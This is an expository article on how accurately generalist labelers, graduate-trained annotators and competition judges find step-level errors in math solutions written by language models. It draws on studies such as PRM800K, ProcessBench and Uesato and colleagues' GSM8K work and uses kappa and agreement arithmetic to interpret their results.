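# Generalist annotators versus domain experts at detecting errors in reasoning steps

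## What a step label is and how labelers are compared

A step label is a judgement that one step of a written solution is correct or incorrect. People mostly label mathematical solutions written by language models, and developers use the labels to train and test AI systems. Projects differ on how much mathematics labelers need to know. Some hire people who have passed a short test and may have no mathematics degree, others look for doctoral study, and others look for a record in mathematical competitions. Experts are scarcer, so it matters how much more accurate they are, and on which errors. Comparing labelers requires a common task and measures of accuracy and agreement, though each of these measures can be misleading.

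### Steps, labels and first errors

Most step labels are used to train process reward models, which score each step of a solution. Outcome reward models learn only from whether the final answer is right. Step labels are attractive because they locate the mistake, whereas a wrong final answer shows only that there is one. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes two main uses for the step scores. A developer can have a language model write many solutions and keep the one with the best scores, or can use the scores as rewards while training the language model. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), the OpenAI paper that released the PRM800K collection of about 800,000 step labels, used the scores to choose among solutions. Its model estimated the probability that each step was correct, and the researchers multiplied these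 probabilities, so one doubtful step lowers the score of the whole solution.

Developers also need step labels to test whether AI systems can find errors. People first mark the errors in a set of solutions, and the test counts how often the system finds the same ones. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of this kind on recent open-ended problems, took over 500 hours of human annotation. Other labeling methods need less human work. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) lists automated judges and a sampling method, in which a model continues from a given step many times and the step earns credit if the continuations reach the right answer. Automatic labels can still be worse than human ones, according to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey that treats getting reliable step labels without exhaustive human work as the field's central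 difficulty.

Each project's instructions define what counts as a correct step. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) treats a step as erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what came before. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), which deals with proofs, also has annotators check that the conditions of any standard result hold where the proof uses it, and treat plausible but unsupported assertions with caution. Lightman and colleagues allowed a third label, "neutral", for ambiguous steps, such as a technically valid move that is a poor suggestion. Two labelers who understand the mathematics equally well can therefore disagree if they apply different standards.

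One school-level problem in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, a DeepMind study by Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), asks by how many crates Sam missed his target of selling 120 crates of bread in a week. He sold 20 over the weekend, 15 on Tuesday, 12 on Wednesday and 18 on Thursday. Annotators had to find the first major mistake in a solution, meaning a step that is incorrect or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right solution. Every step before it counts as correct, and every step from there on counts as incorrect.

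| Step | What the model wrote, in short | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 − 20 − 15 − 12 − 18 | correct |
| 2 | 120 − 55 = 65 crates | incorrect (first error) |
| 3 | He sold only 65 of 120, so he was off by 120 − 65 = 55 | incorrect |
| 4 | Final answer: 55 | incorrect |

The amounts subtracted in step 1 add up to 65, so step 2 should read 120 − 65 = 55. The model used 55 instead of 65, then subtracted once more, and the two errors cancelled, so the final answer is right. Someone who checks each equation separately finds no error, since 120 − 55 is 65. A lenient reader might also accept step 2, because the expression in step 1 equals 55 and subtracting that from 120 gives the number of crates sold. The annotator did not read it that way, which shows that people can disagree about a step even in grade-school arithmetic.

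Many projects stop labeling at the first error, as this one did, partly because the later labels have no clear meaning. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test of error-finding, gives the example of a step that computes x = 2 when x should be 3. The algebra that follows may be correct but use the wrong number. Jia and colleagues avoid this problem by labeling the solution so far instead of the single step. The label y(t) is 1 if the first t steps contain an error and 0 if they do not. Adding a step cannot remove an earlier error, so y(t + 1) ≥ y(t), and the position of the first error determines all the other labels. A ten-step solution then has only 11 possible labelings, compared with 1,024 if each step were labeled independently.

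Lightman and colleagues also had practical reasons. When a problem has no easily checked final answer, labelers must look for the first mistake to decide whether a solution is correct, so asking them to mark its location adds little work.

The convention suits older models better than newer ones, because recent language models often notice a mistake and repair it, which makes later steps sound again. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) tested three process reward models on solutions with correct final answers, some free of errors and others containing errors that were later corrected. The best model accepted 98% of the error-free solutions and 88% of the self-corrected ones, while the worst accepted 79% and 27%. The paper proposes marking a step wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake, and right if it corrects the mistake or starts a sound new approach. This takes more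 work from labelers, who have to follow the argument past the first error and decide when later steps no longer depend on it.

### Three groups of labelers

A *screened non-specialist* is a paid labeler who qualifies by passing a short test and does not need a mathematics degree. A *graduate-trained annotator* has master's or doctoral study in mathematics or a closely related subject. A *competition-trained judge* has reached the International Mathematical Olympiad, the world contest for school pupils, or the last rounds of a national selection for it. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) recruited 13 such judges to grade proofs by language models for *The Open Proof Corpus*. The judges gave one verdict per proof, with optional comments on single sentences, so their labels are coarser than step labels.

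The three groups overlap, since an Olympiad medallist may also hold a doctorate. They also can't be ranked in a single order of skill. Some judges for the *Open Proof Corpus* were not qualified to grade undergraduate-level problems, so the project did not assign them any, while the doctoral-level annotators of *ProcessBench* hesitated over Olympiad-level problems. No known study has had all three groups label the same solutions, so comparisons between them usually rely on separate projects that also differed in the problems, the instructions and the help that labelers received.

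### Hit rates, false alarms and agreement

If the true labels are known, two numbers describe a labeler. The *hit rate* is the share of real errors that the labeler marks as errors. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of correct steps, or correct solutions, that the labeler marks as wrong. Statisticians also call the hit rate recall or sensitivity, and they call one minus the false-alarm rate specificity. A single accuracy percentage combines the two and can hide that a labeler makes mostly one kind of mistake. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), a study of wrong labels in image collections, one annotator worked through 30 control items whose true status the researchers knew. The annotator was right on 86% of the items decided and flagged no correct labels, but missed 29% of the wrong ones. In *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026), an automated proof grader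 erred more in the other direction, with a false-reject rate of 18.1% against human labels and a false-accept rate of 8.7%.

True labels are often missing, and projects then report how far labelers agree with one another. *Raw agreement* is the share of items on which two labelers give the same label. It looks impressive whenever most items are correct. Take an invented case in which labelers A and B each judge the same 100 solutions:

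| | B flags an error | B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A flags an error** | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| **A passes** | 5 | 89 | 94 |
| **Total** | 6 | 94 | 100 |

The two labelers agree on 90 of 100 solutions, but 89 of those are solutions that neither flagged. Of the 11 solutions that at least one of them flagged, they both flagged only one.

*Cohen's kappa* subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

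kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose A and B each flag 6% of solutions at random. They would both flag the same solution with probability 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.0036 and both pass it with probability 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.8836, so they would agree by chance with probability 0.8872. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872), or about 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

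The same effect appears in real data. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) discusses two veterinary specialists who examined dogs' eyes to judge whether the dogs were fit for breeding. They agreed on 53 of 60 left eyes, or 88%, but kappa was only 0.18 because nearly every eye was healthy enough and they agreed on only one unfit eye. When Kowalska and colleagues rearranged the data so that fit and unfit were about equally common, but kept the same seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77. In *CrowdMath* (2026), two experts classified 298 posts from online mathematical discussions and agreed on 98.66% of them, with chance agreement at 0.88 and kappa at 0.89. Most posts needed no label, and on the 20 that at least one expert had labelled, agreement was 80%.

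Kappa can be misleading when nearly all solutions are correct. Two excellent labelers will rightly pass nearly all of them, but the formula counts most of that agreement as chance. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* reports the standing criticism that kappa cannot separate agreement due to expertise from agreement due to guessing. Groups of labelers therefore should not be compared by kappa if one group's project had few wrong solutions and the other's had many. Kappa also depends on the form of the question. Two people guessing which of ten steps contains an error seldom pick the same step, so chance agreement is low and kappa is close to raw agreement. When labelers give only a verdict of right or wrong, kappa can be much lower than raw agreement.

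Neither raw agreement nor kappa separates misses from false alarms. Suppose that all 11 flagged solutions in the invented table are wrong and the other 89 are correct. A and B then each have a hit rate of 55% and no false alarms. If instead only the solution that both flagged is wrong, each has a hit rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of about 5%. Both measures are the same in the two cases, but a project manager would want to train the labelers to catch more errors in the first case and to flag fewer correct solutions in the second.

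### From agreement to an error rate

It is tempting to turn agreement into an estimate of accuracy, and under strong assumptions one can. Suppose that two judges each give a verdict of correct or incorrect, and that each is wrong with probability p. They agree when both are right, which has probability (1 − p)², and also when both are wrong, which has probability p². Raw agreement a is therefore

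a = (1 − p)² + p²

and solving for the smaller root gives p = (1 − √(2a − 1)) / 2. Dekoninck and colleagues had two judges grade about a tenth of their proofs. The pairs agreed on 90.4%, and the formula puts the error rate of a single judge at 5%. As a rule of thumb, p is about half the rate of disagreement, since most disagreements come from one person's mistake and either of the two could have made it.

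The formula works only for two-way verdicts. Two labelers who both misplace the first error may well name different steps, so they can disagree even when both are wrong. The formula also assumes that misses are as common as false alarms. If 20 proofs in 100 are wrong, and two judges never flag a correct proof but each independently miss 40% of the wrong ones, they agree on all 80 correct proofs and on 52% of the wrong ones (0.6² + 0.4²), or 90.4 proofs in 100. Judges who miss 40% of wrong proofs could therefore produce the same agreement as in the *Open Proof Corpus*.

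The real judges were surely better than that, because a larger share of their proofs was wrong. If 57% of the double-graded proofs were wrong, as in the corpus overall, and the judges raised no false alarms, an agreement of 90.4% implies that each judge missed about 9% of the wrong proofs, nearly double the 5% that the formula gives. The project's coordinator reviewed the disagreements and found that most came from an error that one judge had overlooked, which gives some support to the assumption that the judges' mistakes were mostly missed errors.

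The formula's weaker assumption is that labelers make mistakes independently, since some errors are hard for everybody. Suppose that 20 of 100 solutions contain an error too subtle for either labeler, and that on the other 80 each labeler is independently wrong 5% of the time. They agree on all of the subtle 20, because both pass them, and on 90.5% of the rest. Total agreement is 92.4%, which gives an error rate of 4% under the formula, but the actual rate is 24%. Errors that everybody misses raise agreement, so a group of similar labelers can score very well on this measure while missing a whole class of mistakes.

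Labelers who share training may make the same mistakes, and shared materials could have the same effect. *AdvancedMathBench* gives its annotators a model's error analyses and first-error predictions, and instructs them not to trust these by default. Judges for the *Open Proof Corpus* saw automatically generated lists of possible issues during much of the project. To check whether these lists biased the judges, Dekoninck and colleagues compared how often the model and the judges agreed before and after the lists were introduced, and found no significant change. This comparison tests whether judges drifted towards the model's verdicts, but it could not reveal errors that both the model and the judges had missed all along.

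### The gold label and who writes it

Hit rates and false-alarm rates avoid these difficulties only if someone knows which steps are wrong. In practice, a project compares each labeler with a *gold label*, which it treats as true and which usually comes from an expert. Lightman and colleagues had researchers mark which steps it was reasonable to call incorrect, and admitted labelers who matched those marks at least 75% of the time. Uesato and colleagues tested candidates on solutions where three of the study's authors agreed about the first major mistake. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng and colleagues required three experts to agree. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), two domain experts graded 48 solutions separately, discussed their differences and settled on a consensus grade. The paper cites their agreement to justify treating the result as a gold standard. Agreement is weak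 evidence of truth when the experts share a blind spot, as the calculation with 20 subtle errors shows.

Errors in the gold labels distort every labeler's score. Foody (2023) calculated the size of this distortion in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*. Suppose one solution in ten is wrong, a labeler catches 80% of the errors and passes 80% of the correct solutions, and the gold labeler is right 90% of the time on both kinds. In 100 solutions, the gold labeler flags 9 of the 10 wrong ones and 9 of the 90 correct ones. If the two people's mistakes are unrelated, the labeler flags 7.2 of those 9 wrong solutions and 1.8 of those 9 correct ones. That is 9 of the 18 solutions the gold labeler flagged, so the labeler's apparent hit rate is 50% instead of 80%. If the two tend to make the same mistakes, the labeler can look more accurate than they are.

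That asymmetry matters most when comparing experts with non-experts. Suppose that 100 solutions are wrong and the expert who writes the gold labels misses 10 of them. A colleague with the same training misses the same 10 and gets a perfect hit rate. A non-specialist who notices different things catches all 100, but is scored as having 10 false alarms and so ranks below the less accurate colleague. Simulations in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, a work on medical tests, partly support this. An imperfect reference often did only limited harm to the estimated difference between two tests' accuracy rates, but the bias was strong when one test's errors closely followed those of the reference and the other's did not. Comparing experts with non-specialists against expert gold labels is close to that case, so the design itself favours the experts.

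Selecting for consensus may instead make non-specialists look closer to experts than they would on an unfiltered sample. If a project keeps only the solutions on which its experts agree, it removes the contested ones, where expertise would probably matter most. Which of the two effects is larger will vary by project.

Some labeling mistakes can be caught without an expert. A solution that ends in a wrong answer must contain an error somewhere, so a labeler who marks every step correct has missed something. This check doesn't work for solutions like the one about Sam's bread, where a faulty step leads to the right number, or for proofs, which often have no final answer to look up.

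## What screened non-specialists achieve

Most of what is known about labelers who qualify through a short test comes from Uesato and colleagues. They used GSM8K, a public collection of grade-school word problems. Doctoral-level annotators later labeled solutions to GSM8K problems too. Uesato's labelers nearly always agreed on where a wrong solution first went wrong, but agreed much less on whether a solution with the right answer contained a mistake. Other projects used harder problems, clearer errors or schoolteachers, and their results help explain the difference.

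### From 91 candidates to 21 labelers

Uesato and colleagues considered evaluating mathematical solutions a special skill, even at grade-school level, so they tested candidates before using their labels. Each candidate judged four solutions and had to find the first major mistake, as agreed on by the researchers, in at least three of them. Of 91 candidates, 21 passed.

The solutions in this project averaged about six steps, so someone who picked steps at random would get at least three of the four questions right, as passing requires, less than 2% of the time. But four questions are too few to screen out mediocre labelers. A candidate who finds the right step 60% of the time passes with probability 0.6⁴ + 4 × 0.6³ × 0.4, or about 48%. Every solution in the test contained a mistake, so the researchers did not learn whether candidates would wrongly flag a fully correct solution.

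The 21 labelers then saw each problem with GSM8K's reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake, if there was one. For 20% of the training problems, two people did this separately. Four of the 21 agreed with their partners less than 75% of the time. The researchers inspected the disagreements, found that these four had typically made the errors, and threw out their work, which was 21% of the training data. All four had passed the entry test, so much of the screening happened in this later check.

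After this cleaning, pairs of labelers agreed on the first incorrect step 92% of the time, with a kappa of 0.915, which is strong given that they had to name the same step. The result is slightly inflated, since the researchers had used the same solutions to decide whom to remove. They expected the inflation to be small because labelers fell into two fairly distinct groups, one with high agreement and one with low. They took more care with the 162 solutions in their validation set, having two people label them and resolving the disagreements themselves.

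The researchers also wanted labelers to write a corrected version of the faulty step, but could not explain this task precisely enough. Some labelers stayed too close to the reference solution even when the model had started on a different, valid approach. There was also no easy way to measure agreement between corrections. The good results therefore apply to identifying a wrong step when given a correct solution for reference.

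### Solutions with the right answer

Uesato and colleagues next used human labels to compare ten versions of their system. For each version, pairs of labelers judged 200 solutions that all reached the correct answer. The labelers now agreed on 87% of verdicts, but kappa was only 0.34.

The 87% sounds close to the earlier 92%, while the fall in kappa looks like a collapse. One can recover what happened from the two published figures. Writing c for chance agreement,

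0.34 = (0.87 − c) / (1 − c)

which gives c ≈ 0.80. Suppose that both labelers flag the same share q of solutions. Chance agreement is then q² + (1 − q)², and this equals 0.80 when q is about 0.11. Each labeler therefore flags about 11 solutions in 100. They disagree on 13, which must split evenly if their rates are equal, so each has about 6.5 flags that the other does not share. That leaves between 4 and 5 solutions that both flag.

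| Per 100 solutions | B flags a mistake | B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A flags a mistake** | 4.6 | 6.5 | 11.1 |
| **A passes** | 6.5 | 82.4 | 88.9 |
| **Total** | 11.1 | 88.9 | 100 |

When one labeler flagged a solution, the other agreed only about 41% of the time. Most of the 87% agreement comes from solutions that neither labeler flagged.

The paper's results can be used to check the 41% from the kappa calculation. Averaged over the ten systems, both labelers flagged 2.4% of solutions and at least one flagged 13.6%, so a labeler's flag had only about a 30% chance of being confirmed by the other. The published figures do not explain why this is lower, but on either estimate most flags came from only one labeler. For the system with the lowest average error rate across the two labelers, at least one flagged 6.8% of solutions, or about 14 of the 200, and none was flagged by both.

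These figures are consistent with a very wide range of hit rates. If labelers never flag a correct solution and miss errors independently, the chance that B confirms A's flag equals B's hit rate. Under those assumptions, the kappa estimate implies that each labeler catches 41% of flawed solutions and that about 27% of all solutions are flawed. If instead the only flawed solutions are those that both labelers flagged, each labeler catches all of them and wrongly flags about 7% of the correct ones. The true hit rate is probably between 41% and 100%, but it could be lower if both labelers tend to miss the same mistakes.

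Uesato and colleagues argue that agreement is lower on solutions with the right answer because it can be harder to judge whether a step is incorrect, whereas a solution with a wrong answer often has a fairly clear-cut mistaken step. Their examples support this and show that the difficulty has little to do with advanced mathematics. One problem says that Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and goes out three times a day. The model correctly computes six masks a day, then writes that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day", and correctly doubles six to get the two-day total. Uesato and colleagues count this as an error, which a labeler would miss by checking the arithmetic but not the meaning of each sentence.

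The paper also prints five randomly chosen solutions that labelers flagged even though the final answer was correct. The authors disagree with one flag, which a labeler raised because of a blank step before the final answer. In another solution, the flagged step correctly multiplies 60 cookies by $0.10 to get $6, but its calculator expression contains 0.1000000000000002 instead of 0.1. Five cases are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, but they make it unlikely that every flag raised by only one labeler was a real error that the other missed.

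Kappa also fell partly because labelers now judged the whole solution instead of naming a step. Disagreement rose moderately, from 8% to 13%.

Labels this noisy can still separate systems that differ a lot. The worst of the ten systems had mistakes in 7.9% of its right-answer solutions, counting only those that both labelers flagged. The best had mistakes in 6.8%, counting all those that either labeler flagged. The worst system therefore has the higher rate even when the counting method favours it over the best. The labels cannot rank several of the better systems, which differ by less than a percentage point.

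### Harder problems and hidden checks

Lightman and colleagues collected the PRM800K labels on problems from MATH, a set of secondary-school competition problems much harder than GSM8K. They report that their labelers passed a test but do not mention requiring a degree. For roughly the first 5% of the labels, labelers compared alternative next steps and could write their own. This was slow and repetitive, so for the rest of the project the researchers showed labelers complete solutions and ended the task at the first incorrect step.

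The entry test for this second phase had 30 questions, and candidates had to match the researchers' labels on at least 75%. Uesato and colleagues had set the same threshold on a four-question test, which is far less selective. If the questions were equally hard, a candidate who is right 60% of the time would pass the four-question test nearly half the time and the 30-question test about 4% of the time. Lightman and colleagues then collected labels in ten rounds and hid 10 to 20 test questions in each. They removed labelers whose performance had fallen too far and used common mistakes to write teaching material for the others.

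The test questions measured roughly how often labelers caught known errors. They gave little information about false alarms on fully correct solutions, which labelers seldom saw. The researchers chose solutions that their current process reward model rated highly but that had a wrong final answer, so only 13.2% of solutions in the second phase reached the correct answer. A labeler who marked an error in every solution would have been right about nearly 87% of them.

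PRM800K's labelers also knew the correct final answer, though they had no reference solution. In most cases, then, they could see from the start that there was an error and only had to find it. This is the situation in which Uesato's labelers agreed well. It's unclear how PRM800K's labelers would have done on MATH solutions with correct answers but faulty reasoning.

In one example from the released data's documentation, the problem asks for the greatest common factor of 200,000 and 20!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20. In its third step, the model writes 200,000 as 2⁵ × 10⁴, which equals 320,000. The labeler marked the step as wrong and spent over four and a half minutes on the solution, including four alternative versions of that step. One multiplication is enough to catch this error, but many other steps in such solutions take more work, such as checking whether a count has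 covered every case.

Longer solutions are also harder to label, because each step gives annotators another chance to disagree. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, report an average of 13.3 steps for PRM800K solutions, against 5.9 for a set of GSM8K solutions. *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026) examines questions that take several linked pieces of reasoning to answer, and reports that two annotators disagreed about the soundness of at least one step in 22.9% of responses. As a rough illustration, if labelers disagree on 13% of six-step solutions and every step carries the same independent risk of disagreement, they would disagree on about 26% of 13-step solutions (1 − 0.87^(13/6)). This estimate does not account for harder mathematics.

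Lightman and colleagues report the 75% threshold but not the average score of the labelers they admitted or how often those labelers agreed with each other. The threshold shows only that an admitted labeler could have missed up to a quarter of the known errors in the entry test. The released data would allow a much better estimate, because each solution has an anonymous labeler identifier and a flag showing whether it was a test question, and every labeler received the same test questions. No known study has used these data to calculate how often each labeler matched the researchers, how far the labelers agreed, or whether they improved with practice.

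The performance of the process reward model trained on these labels is indirect evidence that the labels were good. The model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems. On 234 recent questions from science and mathematics exams, it reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model trained on a much larger set of solutions. But a model trained on hundreds of thousands of labels can average out a lot of random error, so its success does not establish how accurate any one label is.

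### When the errors are clear-cut

Non-specialists agreed most on simpler puzzles. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023), Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues asked annotators without domain expertise to find the first logical error in step-by-step answers by PaLM 2, a Google language model. The resulting collection, BIG-Bench Mistake, has four tasks with human labels. At least three people judged each of the 300 solutions per task, and the majority decided the label.

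The paper measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which works like kappa but allows more than two labelers. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 again means perfect agreement.

| Task | Krippendorff's alpha | Wrong final answers, of 300 | Solutions with a marked mistake, of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words alphabetically | 0.979 | 255 | 266 |
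| Tracking shuffled objects | 0.998 | 255 | 260 |
| Logical deduction | 0.996 | 255 | 294 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 0.984 | 255 | 238 |

Tyen and colleagues chose the tasks partly because mistakes in them would be unambiguous and would need no expertise to identify. In one word-sorting problem, for example, the model has to put *hypochlorite*, *ponderosa*, *phone* and *credulity* in order, but the fourth step of its solution omits *hypochlorite*. Any careful reader can see this mistake, and nobody is likely to dispute it. The near-perfect agreement is therefore partly a result of the choice of tasks, and is weak evidence of how non-specialists would do on mathematics where people can dispute what counts as an error.

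Only 255 of the logical-deduction solutions had a wrong answer, yet annotators marked a mistake in 294, so they must have marked one in at least 39 of the 45 solutions with a right answer. Alpha was 0.996, so they can hardly have disagreed about these. Labelers can evidently agree on errors in right-answer solutions if the task's rules are strict enough. The vagueness of everyday language in word problems probably troubled Uesato's labelers more than the right answers themselves.

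The arithmetic row shows a different weakness, since 255 solutions had a wrong answer but only 238 had a marked mistake. Most annotators therefore found no mistake in at least 17 of the wrong-answer solutions. Some of these may be correct answers in an unexpected format, because Tyen and colleagues checked answers by exact match. Any others contain errors that most annotators overlooked. If all 17 do, the labels missed at least 7% of the flawed solutions despite almost perfect agreement, as would happen if annotators made the same mistakes.

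### Schoolteachers

Teachers might be better at finding mistakes in school mathematics because it is part of their job. For *Stepwise Verification and Remediation of Student Reasoning Errors* (2024), Daheim, Macina and colleagues recruited teachers through Prolific, a website where researchers hire participants. All had taught at school level, for 12 years on average. After a practice problem, they marked the first error in each incorrect solution to a GSM8K problem, sorted it into one of eight categories and described it. They could consult a reference solution. Two teachers labeled 10% of the solutions, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.75.

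This is well below the 0.915 of Uesato's labelers, who worked on problems from the same collection with the same kind of help. The teachers were not necessarily worse, because Uesato and colleagues tested their labelers and removed the four who agreed least with others. If those four had agreed with their partners 60% of the time, for example, keeping them would have lowered overall agreement from 92% to about 85%. Daheim and colleagues selected teachers by occupation and Prolific record and discarded badly formatted error descriptions, but they do not describe removing teachers for low agreement.

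The two sets of solutions also differed. For each problem, the teachers' set used the most common wrong solution among 50 written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. This probably favours misreadings of the problem over random arithmetic slips, and it is harder to say where a misreading begins. In one problem, Carl sells watermelons for $3 each and goes home with $105 and 18 watermelons. The solution treats the 18 as sold. The first sentence introduces the calculation of Carl's earnings from selling the 18 watermelons, and the second multiplies 18 by $3. Two teachers who fully understand the mistake could reasonably disagree about which of these sentences to mark.

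The disagreement matters to anyone who treats the labels as gold labels. If chance agreement was between 20% and 30%, a kappa of 0.75 means two teachers named the same step 80% to 83% of the time. An AI system as good as a second teacher would then score only about 80% to 83% against the first teacher's labels. Srivatsa and colleagues tested six language models on these labels, and the best located 65% of the first errors. In some of the remaining 35%, the model's choice must have been as defensible as the teacher's.

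A language model wrote all of what the paper calls student solutions. Hsu, Tang and Yen (2025) argue in *MathEDU* that simulated students often fail to reason as real ones do, so they collected 4,048 handwritten solutions from six university students. Three experts in mathematics education judged every solution and reached an alpha of 0.78 on the type of error. This is close to the teachers' 0.75, but the comparison shows little about expertise because naming an error's type is a different task from locating where the error first appears. The students also wrote very little, and one averaged less than one word of English per three problems, apart from the algebra. A labeler has to guess what such a student was thinking, whereas language models usually spell out their steps.

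The interface can also affect labelers' accuracy. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), participants found the exact wrong step most often when an interactive graph displayed the model's reasoning. Interface differences between projects can hide a difference in labelers' skill or be mistaken for one.

### Mistakes by older models

The model-written solutions in these projects all came from systems built between about 2022 and 2024: a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, an early GPT-4 model, PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. Tyen and colleagues chose their tasks partly because PaLM 2 was bad at them. Later models make far fewer mistakes of this kind. According to Srivatsa and colleagues, the open model Llama 3.1 405B solved 96.8% of GSM8K problems by 2024. The figures therefore measure how well non-specialists catch slips in short school-level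 solutions, and can't be extended to the long arguments in which current models still go wrong.

Labelers may agree less about which solutions are flawed as models improve. Uesato and colleagues evaluated ten systems. For the three that chose an answer by majority vote among many solutions, both labelers flagged about 25% of the solutions that at least one flagged. The other seven used a reward model to pick the best solution and made fewer mistakes overall, and for these the share was only about 10%. The numbers are small, but one would expect this pattern even if the labelers' skill stayed the same. If a labeler wrongly flags 3% of correct solutions, the false alarms are few compared with the real errors when 20% of solutions are flawed, but they outnumber the real errors when only 2% are flawed.

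## What annotators with graduate training achieve

Projects usually hire people with graduate training when the problems are too hard for labelers who have only passed a short test. Few publish figures on how well their annotators did. The best record comes from *ProcessBench*, whose annotators all had doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics. They often disagreed about where a solution first goes wrong, even on grade-school problems, and they found Olympiad-level solutions hard to judge without a reference solution.

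### Agreement among doctoral annotators

Zheng and colleagues took problems from GSM8K, MATH, and two public collections of Olympiad-level problems, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve open models wrote the solutions, and a language model then changed the paragraph breaks so that each paragraph contained one complete step. The annotators had to pass an examination and a tutorial before they looked for the first error in each solution.

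In one problem, the task is to find a whole number n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. The model correctly subtracts 360 to get cos 208°. In the third step it uses cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign, and so it reaches cos 28° when the answer is 152. An annotator needs only school trigonometry to catch this. Other errors are harder to pin down, because missing conditions and missing justifications also counted as errors, and two mathematicians can easily differ on how much justification a step needs. Annotators were also encouraged to rely on their own expertise for anything the instructions didn't list.

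Three annotators judged each solution. If they all gave the same answer, it became the label. If not, the project added a fourth annotator and, if needed, a fifth, until three agreed. It discarded solutions on which no three of the five agreed, and about 30% of solutions overall. The table shows how many annotators it took to label the remaining solutions.

| Problems | Final label | Solutions | First three agreed | Needed a fourth | Needed a fifth |
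|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | has an error | 207 | 66.7% | 21.3% | 12.1% |
| MATH | has an error | 594 | 59.4% | 24.4% | 16.2% |
| OlympiadBench | has an error | 661 | 52.8% | 24.1% | 23.1% |
| Omni-MATH | has an error | 759 | 47.8% | 25.6% | 26.6% |
| GSM8K | correct | 193 | 95.9% | 3.6% | 0.5% |
| MATH | correct | 406 | 91.9% | 4.7% | 3.4% |
| OlympiadBench | correct | 339 | 85.0% | 9.1% | 5.9% |
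| Omni-MATH | correct | 241 | 80.1% | 13.7% | 6.2% |

These percentages leave out the discarded solutions, so raw agreement was lower. The first three annotators agreed on about 66% of all the solutions kept. Almost none of the discarded solutions can have had three matching answers, so including them lowers the share to about 46%. The paper does not report how many solutions were discarded from each collection. If more were discarded from the harder collections, as seems likely, the percentages for those collections overstate agreement the most.

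Three people agree less often than two, so these figures can't be compared directly with results for pairs. When the first three annotators did not all agree, at most one of the three possible pairs did. Pairs therefore agreed at most 78% of the time on GSM8K solutions with an error (66.7% plus a third of the rest) and at most 65% of the time on Omni-MATH solutions with an error.

The closest comparison is with the schoolteachers recruited by Daheim and colleagues, who also marked the first error in faulty GSM8K solutions. They agreed on the step roughly 80% to 83% of the time, slightly more often than the doctoral annotators did, even though the doctoral annotators' sample excluded the most disputed solutions. Uesato's screened non-specialists agreed 92% of the time, but their sample mixed correct and faulty solutions, and the researchers had removed four labelers. These non-specialists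 also looked only for major mistakes, whereas an annotator for *ProcessBench* could flag a missing justification. These comparisons suggest that a doctorate does little to make people agree about errors in grade-school arithmetic, though they don't show that the doctoral annotators were less accurate.

### Disputed solutions and missed errors

Adding annotators helps most when disagreements come from random slips, and most of the disagreements here did not. Suppose that each annotator independently gives the right answer with probability q, and that wrong answers never match. The project then keeps a solution if at least three of five annotators would be right, so a discard rate of 30% implies that q is about 0.61. The first three annotators would have agreed on only 32% of the kept solutions (0.61³ / 0.70), about half the real figure. The mismatch is similar if every discarded solution is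 assumed to contain an error and correct solutions are left out. The annotators must have found many solutions easy and disagreed about a large minority. Extra votes can correct for a careless reading but can't settle whether a step needed more justification.

Zheng and colleagues did not publish the accuracy of individual annotators. The nearest substitute is how often an annotator gave the answer that became the final label. When a solution needed a fourth annotator, three of the four gave that answer, and when it needed a fifth, three of the five did. On solutions with an error, this rate averages 90% for GSM8K, 87% for MATH, 85% for OlympiadBench and 83% for Omni-MATH. On correct solutions, it ranges from 94% to 99%. These figures overstate the annotators' accuracy because each annotator's own vote helped decide the label and the most disputed solutions had been removed.

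The annotators' results are still useful for interpreting the test scores of AI systems. *ProcessBench* scores a system by the harmonic mean of its accuracy on faulty and on correct solutions. The average annotator would score about 94 on GSM8K and 88 on Omni-MATH by that measure. OpenAI's o1-mini, a model from 2024 that saw no reference solutions, scored 93.2 and 82.4. The labels therefore make it hard to tell whether a system has become better than a single annotator.

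Annotators agreed more on correct solutions partly because there is only one way to mark a solution correct, while the first error in a faulty nine-step solution could be placed at any of nine steps. Errors that all three annotators missed may also have raised agreement, because those solutions were counted as correct with perfect agreement. The researchers could detect such misses only when the final answer was wrong. Annotators accepted every step of a solution with a wrong answer in fewer than 1% of cases, mostly on Olympiad-level problems, and the project discarded those solutions. This low rate is only weak evidence that annotators rarely miss errors, because annotators who have the reference answer can see that a solution with a wrong answer must contain one.

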